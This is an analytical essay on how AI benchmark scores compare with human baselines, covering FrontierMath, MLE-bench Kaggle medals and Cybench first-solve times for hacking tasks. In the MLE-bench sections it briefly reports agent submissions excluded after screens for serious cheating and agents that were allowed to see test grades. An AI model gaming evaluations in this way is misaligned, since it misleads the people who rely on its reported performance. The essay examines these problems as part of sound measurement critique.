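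The clearest gains are on Tier 4, a harder set of problems that Epoch AI added in July 2025, after the competition. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of the problems, typically condensing a few weeks of research into each one. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved six problems (13%) on each of two runs and eight distinct problems (17%) across both. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set.

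Epoch AI declared Tier 4 saturated later that month. According to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), this was because AI had now solved every problem at least once, counting all models and all runs. This union score is only slightly higher than the 97.6% that one model scored alone, but the gap was much larger in 2025, when the union was 57% and the best single run was 29%.

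People have no comparable score on Tier 4. Each author solved their own problem, so their union score would be 100% if the benchmark had contained no errors. But they chose their problems and had weeks to work on them, which is even more generous than pooling the answers of eight teams after an afternoon. Astra's result is still strong evidence that a single AI system can now solve more of this kind of problem than forty talented mathematicians could in 4.5 hours, because Astra's problems were harder and the competition's union score gave the people more attempts. It doesn't show how Astra would compare with a specialist in the right field who had a month.

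### A single scale for experts and committees

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab has tried to put individuals and groups on the same scale as AI models. It started from the Rosetta Stone framework, a statistical method that Epoch AI and Google DeepMind researchers developed to compare models that have taken different tests. The method assumes that one underlying ability explains performance on every benchmark. It estimates a capability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, using models that have taken several tests to link the tests. The Policy Lab added groups of people to the data as if they were models.

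| Group or model | Score on the Policy Lab's scale |
|---|---|
| Top performers | 4.53 |
| Committee of experts in the field | 2.97 |
| GPT-5 | 2.81 |
| Individual experts in the field | 2.54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.54 |
| Skilled generalists | 1.54 |
| Average people | 0.55 |

GPT-5 was the strongest model in the database. The Policy Lab concludes that models passed domain experts in 2025 and are approaching expert committees, and it forecasts that they will reach top performers by October 2027. By these numbers, a committee seems to be 0.43 above a single expert, and an exceptional individual seems to be far ahead of both.

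The data cannot support such precise comparisons. Most groups have only two to four scores, and no technical benchmark has both an individual expert's score and a committee's. The expert value comes from the two GPQA Diamond baselines and the estimated MMLU score, while two other benchmarks supply the committee value. The gap of 0.43 therefore depends on how hard AI models find the four tests, not on an experiment comparing experts alone with experts in a group.

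The committee's two scores also measure different things. One is the 35% union score from the FrontierMath competition, which the Policy Lab entered as a score on the whole benchmark even though it comes from 23 problems with a different mix of difficulty. The other, 79.6% on the finance part of PRBench, is how often human experts agreed with one another. Two experts can agree and both be wrong, so agreement does not measure how well a committee would do the work.

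The top-performer value has an equally narrow basis of two scores. One is the top player's 90% on the GeoBench benchmark. The other is the olympiad medallist's 90% on MATH. His score covers all five difficulty levels, but the data lists it as a score on the hardest level alone. If he scored lower on the hardest problems, as seems likely, the scale puts top performers too high.

The Policy Lab acknowledges that the assumption of a single ability also does not hold for people. When it included common-sense tests, which people find easy and AI models have historically found hard, average humans ranked above domain experts. It removed eight of the 38 benchmarks from its main analysis to avoid this. Even then, the scale is better read as a rough ordering of scores from different people on different tests than as a measure of how much better a group performs than its members.

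The Policy Lab's wider list contains one test with scores for both individuals and a group of similar people. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, the average individual scored 77% and a panel scored 98%. A puzzle counted for the panel if at least two participants solved parts of it within two tries. The large increase comes from the evaluators' generous way of combining separate attempts, and is not evidence about whether the participants would have done better by talking to one another.

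### Matching the attempts

A fair comparison gives both sides the same number of attempts and the same way of choosing among those attempts. If the human reference is the highest scorer among 100 people, the closest equivalent is the highest-scoring of 100 AI runs. In MLE-bench, for example, the number of runs used for a pass@k score can change how an AI system compares with a Kaggle field.

An unequal comparison is still informative if the side with fewer attempts wins. A model that beats a union of eight teams in one run would also beat it with eight. A win by the side with more attempts is much weaker evidence. The News International's *AI cracks two-decade-old math problem, shocks mathematician* reports that GPT-5.4 solved a FrontierMath problem that the mathematician Bartosz Naskrecki had worked on for nearly 20 years. The model succeeded in one of 11 attempts. It was therefore capable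 of solving the problem, but a single run would probably have given a wrong answer.

The report did at least give the number of tries. Developers of AI systems often omit this number when they announce mathematical discoveries, and they rarely list the problems their systems failed to solve. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, call such announcements "a numerator without a denominator". A human union score has the same problem if nobody reports how many people tried.

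The same number of attempts can involve very different amounts of work. In the 2025 competition, o4-mini-medium took about 5 to 20 minutes per problem, while a team of five had more than 22 hours of combined working time for the whole set. Epoch AI thought the teams might have done substantially better with more time, since people often keep improving after an AI system's performance has levelled off. A tester could reasonably count the team's session as one attempt or as five people's work, but would have to count an AI system that runs five copies of itself the same way.

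## What does a Kaggle medal in MLE-bench show?

MLE-bench compares AI agents with competition fields instead of hired experts. Its main score is the share of 75 past Kaggle competitions in which an agent's result would have earned at least a bronze medal. The original competitions offered about $1.9 million in prizes for work such as predicting how mRNA vaccine molecules degrade and detecting ink in ancient scrolls. When OpenAI published the benchmark in 2024, the best agent earned a medal in 17% of the competitions. By late 2026, the best agents earned medals in about three quarters of them.

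### Rerunning an old competition

The organisers of a Kaggle competition publish a training set with the right answers and a test set without them. Entrants train a model on the training set and upload its predictions for the test set. During the competition, Kaggle scores the predictions on one part of the test set and shows the results on a public leaderboard. The final ranking, or private leaderboard, uses the other part, so entrants can't win by tuning their models to the public scores.

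Chan and colleagues started with 5,673 completed competitions and dropped the "community" ones, which Kaggle checks less carefully. From the remaining 586, they chose 75 with clear instructions and scoring that can run locally. They sorted these by how long an experienced engineer would need today to produce a sensible solution, excluding model training time. 22 competitions would take under two hours, 38 would take two to ten hours, and 15 would take more than ten. Many developers test only on the 22 easiest (MLE-bench Lite) because a single run of all 75 takes 1,800 hours on a graphics processor (GPU).

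Kaggle often keeps the test answers secret even after a competition ends. In those cases Chan and colleagues built a new test set by holding back some of the training examples, usually 10%. The agent trains its model on the rest. A program then scores the model's predictions and finds where that score would have ranked on a saved copy of the private leaderboard.

In the standard setup, an agent has 24 hours per competition and a computer with one Nvidia A10 GPU. It must train a model to make the predictions instead of writing them itself, and it may not look up other people's solutions. It can check whether its submission file has the right format, but it doesn't learn its score.

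### Ten per cent or forty

MLE-bench applies Kaggle's medal thresholds to all 75 competitions, including some in which Kaggle awarded no medals. The thresholds depend on the number of teams.

| Medal | Up to 99 teams | 100–249 teams | 250–999 teams | 1,000 teams or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | Top 10% | Top 10 | Top 10, plus one place per 500 teams | Top 10, plus one place per 500 teams |
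| Silver | Top 20% | Top 20% | Top 50 | Top 5% |
| Bronze | Top 40% | Top 40% | Top 100 | Top 10% |

In a competition with 120 teams, gold medals go down to 10th place, silver to 24th and bronze to 48th. With 3,000 teams, gold goes down to 16th place, silver to 150th and bronze to 300th. Bronze therefore requires a top 40% finish in the smaller competition and a top 10% finish in the larger one. Gold in the smaller competition requires a top 8% finish, which is only slightly more selective than bronze in the larger one.

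Chan and colleagues say medal thresholds vary between competitions so that a given medal reflects a similar level of achievement in each. That could be true if small competitions attract stronger entrants on average, perhaps because hard or specialised problems put off casual ones. If entrants are equally strong in small and large competitions, a medal is much easier to win in a small one.

A "team" is also usually one person. In a panel of Kaggle participations from 2018 to 2025, 73% were solo. An agent that wins a medal has therefore mostly outperformed people who worked alone, so its rank shows little about how it would compare with a well-organised group. An agent can win even a gold medal without finishing ahead of the competition's winner.

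Because the thresholds are relative, teams picked at random, one from each leaderboard, would win medals in 10% to 40% of the competitions, depending on the size of the fields. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) lists the sizes of eight MLE-bench fields, from 50 teams to 3,330. In these, a random team has on average about a 26% chance of a medal and a 5% chance of gold. The eight lean towards easier competitions, so the figures for all 75 may be different, but an agent with a medal rate of 20% could easily be no better than a typical entrant.

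Small fields can also dominate a count of gold medals. In *MLE-World* (2026), agents won 31 golds across 17 MLE-bench tasks. A single task with a small leaderboard accounted for 17 of those golds, and 12 tasks had none. One method beat another by 9.8 percentage points on gold medals but trailed it by 4.4 points on average leaderboard percentile. *MLE-World* bases its conclusions on the percentile for this reason. The medal rate also stays the same when an agent makes the large improvement from the bottom of a leaderboard to just below bronze.

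### From 17% to 76%

The best agent at launch combined OpenAI's o1-preview model with AIDE, a scaffold designed for Kaggle competitions that drafts many solutions and keeps improving the promising ones. Over 16 runs, it earned a medal in 16.9% of competitions on average. It beat the median entrant in only 29.4%, partly because 17% of its attempts produced no valid submission. A randomly chosen entrant would beat the median about half the time.

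However, it won gold more often than silver and bronze combined (9.4% of competitions against 7.5%). Chan and colleagues found that agents did well where a well-known method works, but had trouble finding bugs and recovering from mistakes. An agent like this can rank near the top in one competition and not appear on the leaderboard in another.

With eight attempts per competition instead of one, o1-preview's medal rate doubled to 34.1%. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, earned medals in 8.7% of competitions with one attempt and 17.0% with six, which matched o1-preview's rate with one. These are pass@k scores, which count a competition as a success if any of the k attempts earns a medal.

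Those results are two years old. The table compares the best agent at launch with some of the strongest 2026 results across all 75 competitions.

| Agent | Model | Time and hardware per competition | Runs | Medal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE (2024) | o1-preview | 24 hours, one A10 GPU | 16 | 16.9% |
| ScienceFlow | DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Preview | 24 hours, up to two GPUs | 3 | 70.2% |
| Pro² Agent | Gemini 3.5 Flash, supervised by Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24 hours, one A100 GPU | 1 | 70.7% |
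| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.8 | 24–36 hours, shared H100 GPUs | 1 | 73.3% |
| Pro² Agent | Gemini 3.5 Flash, supervised by Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48 hours, one A100 GPU | 1 | 76.0% |
| Praxist | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 24–36 hours, shared H100 GPUs | 1, best attempt reported | 80.0% |

The 76.0% comes from *Pro² Agent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026). The agent keeps a list of problems that seem to be lowering its score, searches the literature for possible remedies, and tests them one at a time. It won 19 gold, 16 silver and 22 bronze medals, and beat the median entrant in 84% of competitions. With the standard 24 hours, it scored 70.7%, the same as an earlier agent, AIBuildAI-2, which used Claude Opus 4.7.

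Chen and colleagues take the improvement from 70.7% to 76.0% as evidence that their agent keeps winning more medals when given more time. That may well be true, but the improvement is a difference of four competitions, and with one run at each time limit, luck could account for much of it.

Praxist's 80.0% is inflated by the way its submissions were chosen. For each competition, Li, Murtadha and colleagues (2026), in *Praxist*, report the attempt with the highest official score, after removing attempts that failed an integrity check. In effect, the answer key helps choose the submission. Kaggle entrants have to choose before they see the private leaderboard, and Pro² Agent chose using scores on held-back training data. Li, Murtadha and colleagues themselves decline to compare their results with the public MLE-bench leaderboard.

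They ran Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, on the same machines. Its 73.3% is in some ways the most telling figure in the table, because the choice of scaffold made a large difference in 2024. GPT-4o earned medals in 8.7% of competitions with AIDE, but in 4.4% and 0.8% with two general-purpose scaffolds. By 2026 a general-purpose tool came within three points of an agent built for this kind of work, although on more powerful hardware. Claude Code's result might have been higher, but five competitions had no accepted score after a screen for serious cheating, and Li, Murtadha and colleagues counted them as failures.

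Extra attempts seem to matter less than they used to. *ScienceFlow* (2026) reports three runs on every competition. The average run earned medals in 70.2% of competitions, and at least one of the three runs earned a medal in 72.0%. The two extra runs added less than two percentage points, which suggests that ScienceFlow reliably earns a medal in about 50 competitions and rarely comes close enough to earn one by chance in the others.

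### Time, feedback and newer tools

Human entrants often have weeks or months to work on a competition, while agents usually have a day. This should favour the humans, though more time helped early agents only a little. When Chan and colleagues gave GPT-4o 100 hours instead of 24, its medal rate rose from 8.7% to 11.8%. It won most of its medals in the first few hours.

Humans also get feedback that agents in MLE-bench don't. Kaggle commonly lets entrants upload up to five sets of predictions a day and see how each one scores on the public leaderboard. Entrants can end up tuning their models to the public scores, but they can also find out when a model that worked on the training data fails on the test data. An agent has to check for this by setting aside part of the training data and testing its model on that.

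Some developers let agents see their test grades. In *Evolutionary Ensemble Search* (2026), which covers MLE-bench Lite, the grades were visible between rounds of development and influenced later rounds. The paper discloses this and doesn't present its medal count as the success rate of a finished agent. Chen and colleagues' comparison follows the official leaderboard in excluding entries that used such feedback.

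The agents' main advantage is that they compete years later. One of the 75 competitions, held in 2013, asked entrants to identify birds from sound recordings. An agent that enters it today can use methods invented since, so it may win gold with a solution that is now routine. Chan and colleagues tried to allow for this by rating how difficult each competition would be for a present-day engineer. The rating affects which difficulty group a competition belongs to, but the agent still has to beat the original scores.

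The obvious remedy is to use recent competitions. In *KompeteAI*, Kulibaba, Pakhomov and colleagues (2025) assembled 11 from 2024 and 2025, when the human entrants had almost the same tools as the agents. None of the agents they tested won a medal. Their own agent, KompeteAI, beat 14% of the human entrants on average, compared with 47.6% in a set of older competitions from MLE-bench Lite.

Newer tools are only one possible reason for that drop. The recent competitions had large prizes and probably attracted strong entrants, and the models' training data may have included solutions to the older competitions. Kulibaba and colleagues also used a small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and gave it six hours. Their result is a good reason to distrust comparisons with old leaderboards, but it's weak evidence of what agents could do in new competitions in late 2026.

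### Published solutions

Kaggle winners often explain their methods on the site, and a language model's training data can include those explanations. OpenAI knew about this risk. In early experiments, Chan and colleagues found that GPT-4's base model could reproduce several rows of the dataset from Kaggle's well-known "Titanic" competition when given the first few.

They ran three checks:

1. They measured how familiar GPT-4o's base model was with each competition, using the average probability it gave to each successive word or word fragment in the competition's main page and its five most popular discussion posts. GPT-4o did no better in the competitions it knew best.
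2. They rewrote all 75 descriptions to remove any mention of Kaggle and the competition's name. GPT-4o earned medals in 8.4% of the disguised competitions and 8.5% of the originals.
3. They used plagiarism software to compare medal-winning code with up to 50 of the top public notebooks (shared files of code and explanation) from the same competition. None of the submissions passed the 60% similarity level that would have triggered a review.

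These results make it unlikely that GPT-4o owed many of its medals to memorised solutions. They can't exclude a small effect, since the margins of error in the second check could hide a difference of a point or two. The model may also still recognise a dataset when the competition's description is disguised. Plagiarism software detects copied code, but not a winner's strategy that an agent has memorised and implemented in new code.

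The larger problem is that the checks covered a 2024 model that rarely won a medal. Chan and colleagues make no guarantees about future models, and the models that now win medals in three quarters of the competitions have had at least two more years of public writing about Kaggle to learn from. Many agents can also search for ideas as they work. KompeteAI retrieves winning solutions to similar Kaggle competitions, though Kulibaba and colleagues blocked solutions to the competition it was working on. Pro² Agent searches the web and the research literature.

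The Praxist results show that this can affect medals. In nine of the 75 competitions, Li, Murtadha and colleagues threw out the best attempt and everything related to it after the integrity check. They substituted an attempt they considered clean, and in four of the nine the substitute earned a lower medal or none.

Human entrants share notebooks and tips throughout a competition, so learning from other people's code is not in itself cheating. The unfair advantage comes from material published after the deadline, especially the winners' write-ups. MLE-Live, an extension of MLE-bench, avoids this by giving agents only what entrants could have read at the time. It includes 12,951 discussions and 15,733 notebooks from before the deadlines.

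### Official scoring on Kaggle

A rebuilt test set may be easier or harder than the original, and some are tiny. A competition on finding structures in images of kidney tissue originally had eight training images and about ten test images. MLE-bench uses three of the eight training images as its test set, so an agent's medal depends on only three images. The agent's task is also harder because it has only five images to learn from.

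Chan and colleagues tried to keep the new test sets similar to the old ones, and confirmed that sample submissions and gold-medal submissions scored about as expected. However, *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) lists bugs that remained in the scripts that prepare the data for some competitions, along with corrections.

Kaggle still accepts late submissions to some of its old competitions, so researchers can check MLE-bench medals against the real test sets. Kulibaba and colleagues did this for MLE-bench Lite, using about 15 competitions and running each agent once.

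| Model | Agent | Medal rate on Kaggle | Medal rate in MLE-bench | Medal in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | ML-Master | 13% | 27% | 7% |
| o1-preview | R&D-Agent | 13% | 27% | 7% |
| o1-preview | AIDE | 7% | 20% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | MLE-STAR | 13% | 20% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | R&D-Agent | 7% | 13% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | AIDE | 7% | 13% | 0% |

Every agent won fewer medals under Kaggle's official scoring than in MLE-bench. If there were exactly 15 competitions, the percentages correspond to 18 medals in total in MLE-bench and nine on Kaggle. Only three of the 18 MLE-bench medals went to an agent that also won a Kaggle medal in the same competition.

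The small overlap is more worrying than the lower total. Six of the nine Kaggle medals were in competitions where the agent had won no medal in MLE-bench. If MLE-bench were simply too lenient, nearly all nine should have been among the 18. For these agents, an MLE-bench medal in a particular competition was almost useless for predicting how they would do there on Kaggle. The sample is very small, though, and one or two lucky results would change the percentages noticeably.

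An agent that barely reaches bronze can lose its medal when the test set changes slightly, but one that finishes well inside the gold range is much less likely to. Pro² Agent's 22 bronzes are therefore probably more at risk than its 19 golds, and halving the 76% medal rate would not give a sound estimate of the real rate in 2026. Someone would have to submit the newer agents' predictions to Kaggle to find out how many medals they would keep.

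### Eight competitions in progress

An agent that enters a live competition avoids several of these problems. It is scored on the real test set, its competitors have access to the same generation of tools, and nobody has published the winning solution. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) entered their agent, CoMind, in eight live competitions. The agent uses several copies of OpenAI's o4-mini, which read other entrants' public notebooks and discussions, propose new ideas and test them in parallel.

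The last column below applies the MLE-bench thresholds to CoMind's ranks. They are not medals that Kaggle awarded.

| Competition | Place | Teams | Equivalent medal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playground S5E9 | 4 | 1,966 | Gold |
| MABe Behavior | 3 | 51 | Gold |
| Impostor Hunt | 26 | 1,037 | Silver |
| RSNA Aneurysm | 35 | 788 | Silver |
| China Real Estate | 43 | 437 | Silver |
| Diamond Price | 8 | 67 | Silver |
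| DIG4BIO Raman TL | 22 | 167 | Silver |
| ARIEL 2025 | 90 | 827 | Bronze |

On average, CoMind ranked above 92.6% of its competitors. It would have earned a medal in all eight competitions, but it earned one in only 36% of MLE-bench's 75 competitions. Kulibaba and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with their agents doing much worse in recent competitions than in old ones.

The choice of competitions probably explains part of the contradiction. Kulibaba and colleagues looked for competitions with large prizes and strong participation. CoMind's best result was in Kaggle's Playground series, which exists mainly for practice, and two of its other medals came from competitions with fewer than 70 teams. Its ranks were also recorded while the competitions were still running, so other entrants had time to overtake it.

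CoMind also built on its rivals' work. It beat the best public notebook in five of the eight competitions, so in the other three an entrant could have done at least as well by submitting that notebook. In a separate test on 20 older competitions, CoMind did significantly worse without access to public material. Its rank therefore partly measures what the field had already worked out and shared, although the contest is still fair because human entrants can read the same notebooks.

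These eight results are better evidence than a similar number of MLE-bench medals, because most of the conditions were the same for the agent and the human entrants. They support the claim that an agent based on a small 2025 model could outperform most entrants in a range of ordinary competitions. But there are too few results, and the competitions are too mixed, to show that it could regularly challenge the best entrants.

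### "Grandmaster level"

Grandmaster is the highest rank in Kaggle competitions, and Chan and colleagues note that it requires five gold medals. In 2024, Grosnit, Maraval and colleagues claimed this level for their agent, Agent K, in *Large Language Models Orchestrating Structured Reasoning Achieve Kaggle Grandmaster Level*. They credited it with the equivalent of six gold, three silver and seven bronze medals, based on where its results would have ranked in past competitions.

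The paper's own rating of Agent K is much more modest. It places the agent in the top 38% of 5,856 human competitors and describes its overall skill as comparable to that of a Kaggle Expert, two ranks below Grandmaster. Both statements can be true, because the Grandmaster title depends on the number of gold medals, not on how many competitions someone entered to win them. A human spends weeks of evenings and weekends on each additional entry, while an agent's developer can enter as many old competitions as the computing budget allows.

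By the same arithmetic, o1-preview would have qualified too. Chan and colleagues point out, with several caveats, that it averaged seven golds per run of MLE-bench. Yet it finished below the median or made no valid submission in about 70% of the competitions, a record that would not place a person among the best Kaggle competitors in the world.

The medal rate avoids this problem by counting the failures, but it has no human equivalent because no one has ever taken the whole test. Chan and colleagues say the rate's ceiling is comparable to what the very best Kagglers achieve after years of effort, and note that only nine people have ever won medals in 75 different competitions. But those nine people could skip subjects they disliked and drop out of competitions that were going badly, and their medals did not come from the 75 competitions in MLE-bench.

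MLE-bench compares an agent with a different group of people in each of its 75 competitions. The specialists who set the standard in a bird-sound competition may never have entered one on essay grading. Pro² Agent reached medal level in 57 of the 75, with two days for each, and an individual probably couldn't cover so many subjects that quickly. The evidence for this breadth is much stronger than the evidence that the agent outperforms specialists in any one subject.

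## What does a first-solve time in Cybench show?

MLE-bench ranks an agent against all the entrants in a competition, whereas Cybench uses only the first-solve time from each competition field to rate how hard a hacking task is. The times for its 40 tasks range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. Researchers have also used these times to estimate how long the work takes a person, but they are much less reliable for that because each one comes from an exceptionally fast team in a field of hundreds or thousands.

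### Where the times come from

Zhang and colleagues chose tasks from recent competitions aimed at professionals. Sixteen are in cryptography, eight are in web security, and the rest are in areas that include forensics and reverse engineering (working out what a program does from its compiled form). They had to derive the first-solve times differently for each competition.

| Competition | Tasks | Teams | Source of the first-solve time |
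|---|---|---|---|
| HackTheBox Cyber Apocalypse 2024 | 17 | 4,493 | Fastest of the eight teams that solved every challenge, counted from the start of the competition |
| SekaiCTF 2022 and 2023 | 12 | 981 | Automatic announcement of the first solve, counted from the task's release |
| Glacier 2023 | 9 | 831 | Automatic announcement of the first solve, counted from the start of the competition |
| HKCert | 2 | More than 500 | Estimates based on the organisers' messages |

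Any of the 17 HackTheBox times may be later than the task's true first-solve time, because a team that solved that task fastest but failed another isn't among the eight teams.

The two HKCert times are even rougher. Four hours into the competition, the organisers released a second wave of tasks without specifying which ones. At 4 hours and 52 minutes, they announced that four teams had solved a task called MOTP. Zhang and colleagues assumed that MOTP was in the second wave, because the organisers had labelled it easy, and recorded 52 minutes. If it was in the first wave, the teams had nearly five hours to solve it.

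### The 11-minute limit in 2024

Zhang and colleagues gave eight models one attempt at each task, with at most 15 steps. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved seven of the 40 tasks (17.5%). Without hints, all 232 attempts at tasks with a first-solve time above 11 minutes failed.

Eleven tasks had first-solve times of 11 minutes or less, and eight of them were solved by at least one model. The paper's introduction says most attempts at these tasks succeeded, but its detailed results show 31 successes in 88 attempts, or 35%. The division is still sharp, because no attempt succeeded on a task with a longer first-solve time.

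The limit was partly due to the agent, which kept only its last three steps in memory. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved a task with a first-solve time of 2 hours and 3 minutes when it had three attempts, a more flexible terminal and a series of guiding questions. Zhang and colleagues also cite a joint test by the US and UK AI safety institutes, which allowed 100 steps. The best model in that test averaged 26.5% and solved a task with a first-solve time of 75 minutes.

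### The fastest of many teams

Eleven minutes sounds like a trivial amount of work, but it would take most entrants far longer to solve the same task. Suppose that the time teams need for a task is lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve. The median is five hours and the standard deviation of the (natural) logarithm is 1, so about two thirds of teams would take between 1.8 and 13.6 hours. The typical time of the fastest of n teams is then:

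fastest time ≈ m × e^(−σ × E(n))

Here m is the median, σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm, and E(n), from the earlier table, is the expected best of n people in standard deviations above the mean. E(n) has a minus sign because lower times are better.

| Teams that attempt the task | Typical first-solve time |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5 hours |
| 10 | 64 minutes |
| 100 | 24 minutes |
| 1,000 | 12 minutes |
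| 10,000 | 6 minutes |

The task is the same in every row, but it looks easier as more teams enter. An AI system that solved it could be credited with an hour-long task or a six-minute one, depending on how many teams entered.

Reversing the calculation would give the typical team's time, but the answer depends heavily on σ. A SekaiCTF task called Eval Me had a first-solve time of 11 minutes in a field of 981 teams. If all of them attempted it, the median would be about 55 minutes with σ = 0.5, 4.7 hours with σ = 1, and almost a day with σ = 1.5. Cybench doesn't include the other teams' times, so nobody can estimate σ from it. The lognormal model is also doubtful for very easy tasks, since even the best team needs a few minutes to download and read the files.

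Outside elite teams, many people can't solve hard CTF tasks at all. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a study in which novices and technical users, including some with a cybersecurity background, found the harder tasks very difficult even with eight hours and the help of chatbots from August 2025.

### Team size, waiting and sleep

A first-solve time measures a team by the clock, which can differ from working time in several ways.

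A team may have several members, so a time of two hours could mean ten hours of work by five people, or two hours by one of them while the other four did something else.

A first-solve time can also include time when nobody was working on the task. For HackTheBox and Glacier, the clock starts when the competition does. Teams have many tasks to choose from (the 2025 edition of Cyber Apocalypse had 62), so they may open one late or set it aside when they get stuck. A team that opens a task five hours into the competition and solves it in 20 minutes gets a time of 5 hours and 20 minutes. Cybench's longest time, 24 hours and 54 minutes, probably includes sleep and work on other tasks.

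Waiting makes the times longer, whereas picking the fastest team makes them shorter. The two errors may roughly cancel out for some tasks, but there is no reason to expect this in general. Times for easy tasks probably include less waiting, because teams that want to be first will open those tasks early.

Finally, the competitions had different fields. In the invented example, going from Glacier's 831 teams to HackTheBox's 4,493 would cut the typical first-solve time from about 12 minutes to 8. The teams' strength also matters, and good prizes may attract stronger teams. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that first-solve times depend on the competition.

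### Good for ranking tasks, poor for timing people

Most of these problems matter little for ranking tasks by difficulty, because roughly the same field attempts every task in a competition. If the fastest team takes a twenty-fifth of the median time on every task, first-solve times and median times put the tasks in the same order.

The minimum is also more stable than one might expect of a single observation. If the invented contest with 1,000 teams were repeated many times with new entrants, the first-solve time would fall between 8 and 16 minutes in about two thirds of the runs. That is precise enough to distinguish a ten-minute task from a two-hour one, but not from a 15-minute one.

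The usual alternative to first-solve time is the number of points that organisers assign to a task before anyone has attempted it. Zhang and colleagues judged that a task with the highest difficulty rating in another benchmark, drawn from a university competition, was about as hard as a Cybench task with a first-solve time of 45 minutes, which is far below the time for Cybench's hardest task. Teams also have reason to work quickly, since the first to solve a task can earn extra points or prizes, as well as prestige.

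The 2024 results support this use only for large differences in first-solve time. All eight models solved one task with a first-solve time of nine minutes, but none solved another with a time of four minutes. Comparisons between tasks from different competitions need a wider margin because the fields of competitors differ.

First-solve times can show how long a person needs only if they are right in absolute terms, so any distortion in them matters. It is accurate to say that an AI solved a task that took the fastest of 981 teams 11 minutes. Saying that the AI can do 11 minutes of human work makes it sound much weaker than it is if the typical entrant would have needed an afternoon.

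### Time horizons for hacking tasks

Several studies have nevertheless applied METR's time-horizon method to hacking, though they estimate human times in different ways. Peters (2025), in *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, combined Cybench with four sets of mostly easier tasks, for a total of 552 tasks. He found that the best models of mid-2025 had a 50% time horizon of six minutes and that the horizon had doubled about every five months.

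Peters, a software engineer, did the study as a hobby project and acknowledges its weaknesses. Cybench was the only set with times from real competitions. He estimated the times for most of the other sets with help from an AI model. For the other CTF sets he used Cybench tasks as reference points, so errors in the first-solve times could carry over to those estimates. Each model had one attempt per task, with at most 25 tool calls on the harder sets.

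METR's horizon for software tasks was about an hour at the time, ten times as long. Peters thought the speed of elite CTF teams could explain much of the difference. He agreed with a commenter who pointed out that first-solve times are the fastest of a group, not an expert's typical time. Hacking may also be harder for AI models, since one wrong step can ruin an attack with little sign of what went wrong.

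Peters's doubling time is more credible than his six-minute horizon. If all the human times were too short by the same factor, the horizon would be too short by that factor, but the doubling time wouldn't change. The factor probably isn't constant, though, because Peters timed some of the shortest tasks himself, while world-class teams set the times for the longest. This shortens the longest times more than the shortest ones, which would make progress look slower than it was.

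*Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) uses better human data, from Cyber Apocalypse 2025, for which more than 8,000 teams registered. Hack The Box, the company that ran the competition, measures the median time from when a participant first opens a task to when they submit the flag. This excludes the time before a team opens the task and describes a typical solver rather than the fastest. As in METR's baselines, failed attempts don't count, so on hard tasks even the median probably describes unusually able participants.

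The resulting 50% horizon was about one hour. Petrov and Volkov describe this as an hour for a median participant, although their main chart uses the top 1% of teams as its experts. The estimate changes with the share of teams they count as experts, but stays within the same order of magnitude. The way human time was measured can't alone explain the tenfold gap between this estimate and Peters's six minutes, because the AI agents were also developed differently. Outside developers competed for prizes with their own agents, and one team spent about 500 hours building its agent.

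In late 2025, Peters described plans in *Extending Cyber Task Horizons* for a follow-up with several runs per task, real software vulnerabilities as well as CTF tasks, and a paid security expert whose time estimates could be checked against first-solve times. Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, has since published a study involving ten security professionals. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the study estimated a 50% horizon of about three hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, and found that the horizon for AI models has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024.

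The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) timed human experts on more than a third of its own hacking tasks and relies on expert estimates for the others. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports time horizons at an 80% success rate instead of 50%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. With the slope in the earlier worked example, this would be about an hour at 50%.

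| Study | Source of human times | Success rate | Time horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petrov and Volkov, May 2025 | CTF participants, from opening the task to submitting the flag | 50% | About 1 hour | Not estimated |
| Peters, July 2025 | First-solve times, and estimates partly based on them | 50% | 6 minutes | About 5 months |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | Study with ten professionals | 50% | About 3 hours | 5.7 months since 2024 |
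| AISI, 2026 | Timed experts and expert estimates | 80% | 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.7 months from late 2024 to February 2026 |

The column of horizons is not a record of progress, because the human times and success rates differ. The doubling times agree much more closely. AISI's own estimate was eight months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026. With any single model left out, the February estimate would have been between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

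Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did considerably better than either trend predicted. AISI can't say by how much, because its longest task takes 12 hours and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once AISI removed its limit of 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) per task. AISI keeps the limit because, without it, success rates are too high to calculate a horizon. It also has only a few human timings for these six tasks.

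### Cybench scores in 2026

Claude 3 Opus solved 10% of Cybench in 2024. In November 2025, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, which reports the company's safety tests, gave a success rate of about 82% with one attempt per task. Peters cites this figure but notes that it covers only a subset of the tasks. Developers' results often do, so two scores may differ because the developers left out different tasks. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* charts Cybench scores over time and cautions that they come from system-card results on subsets of the problems or from otherwise verified results. Some older scores on the chart are adjusted downwards because of data contamination.

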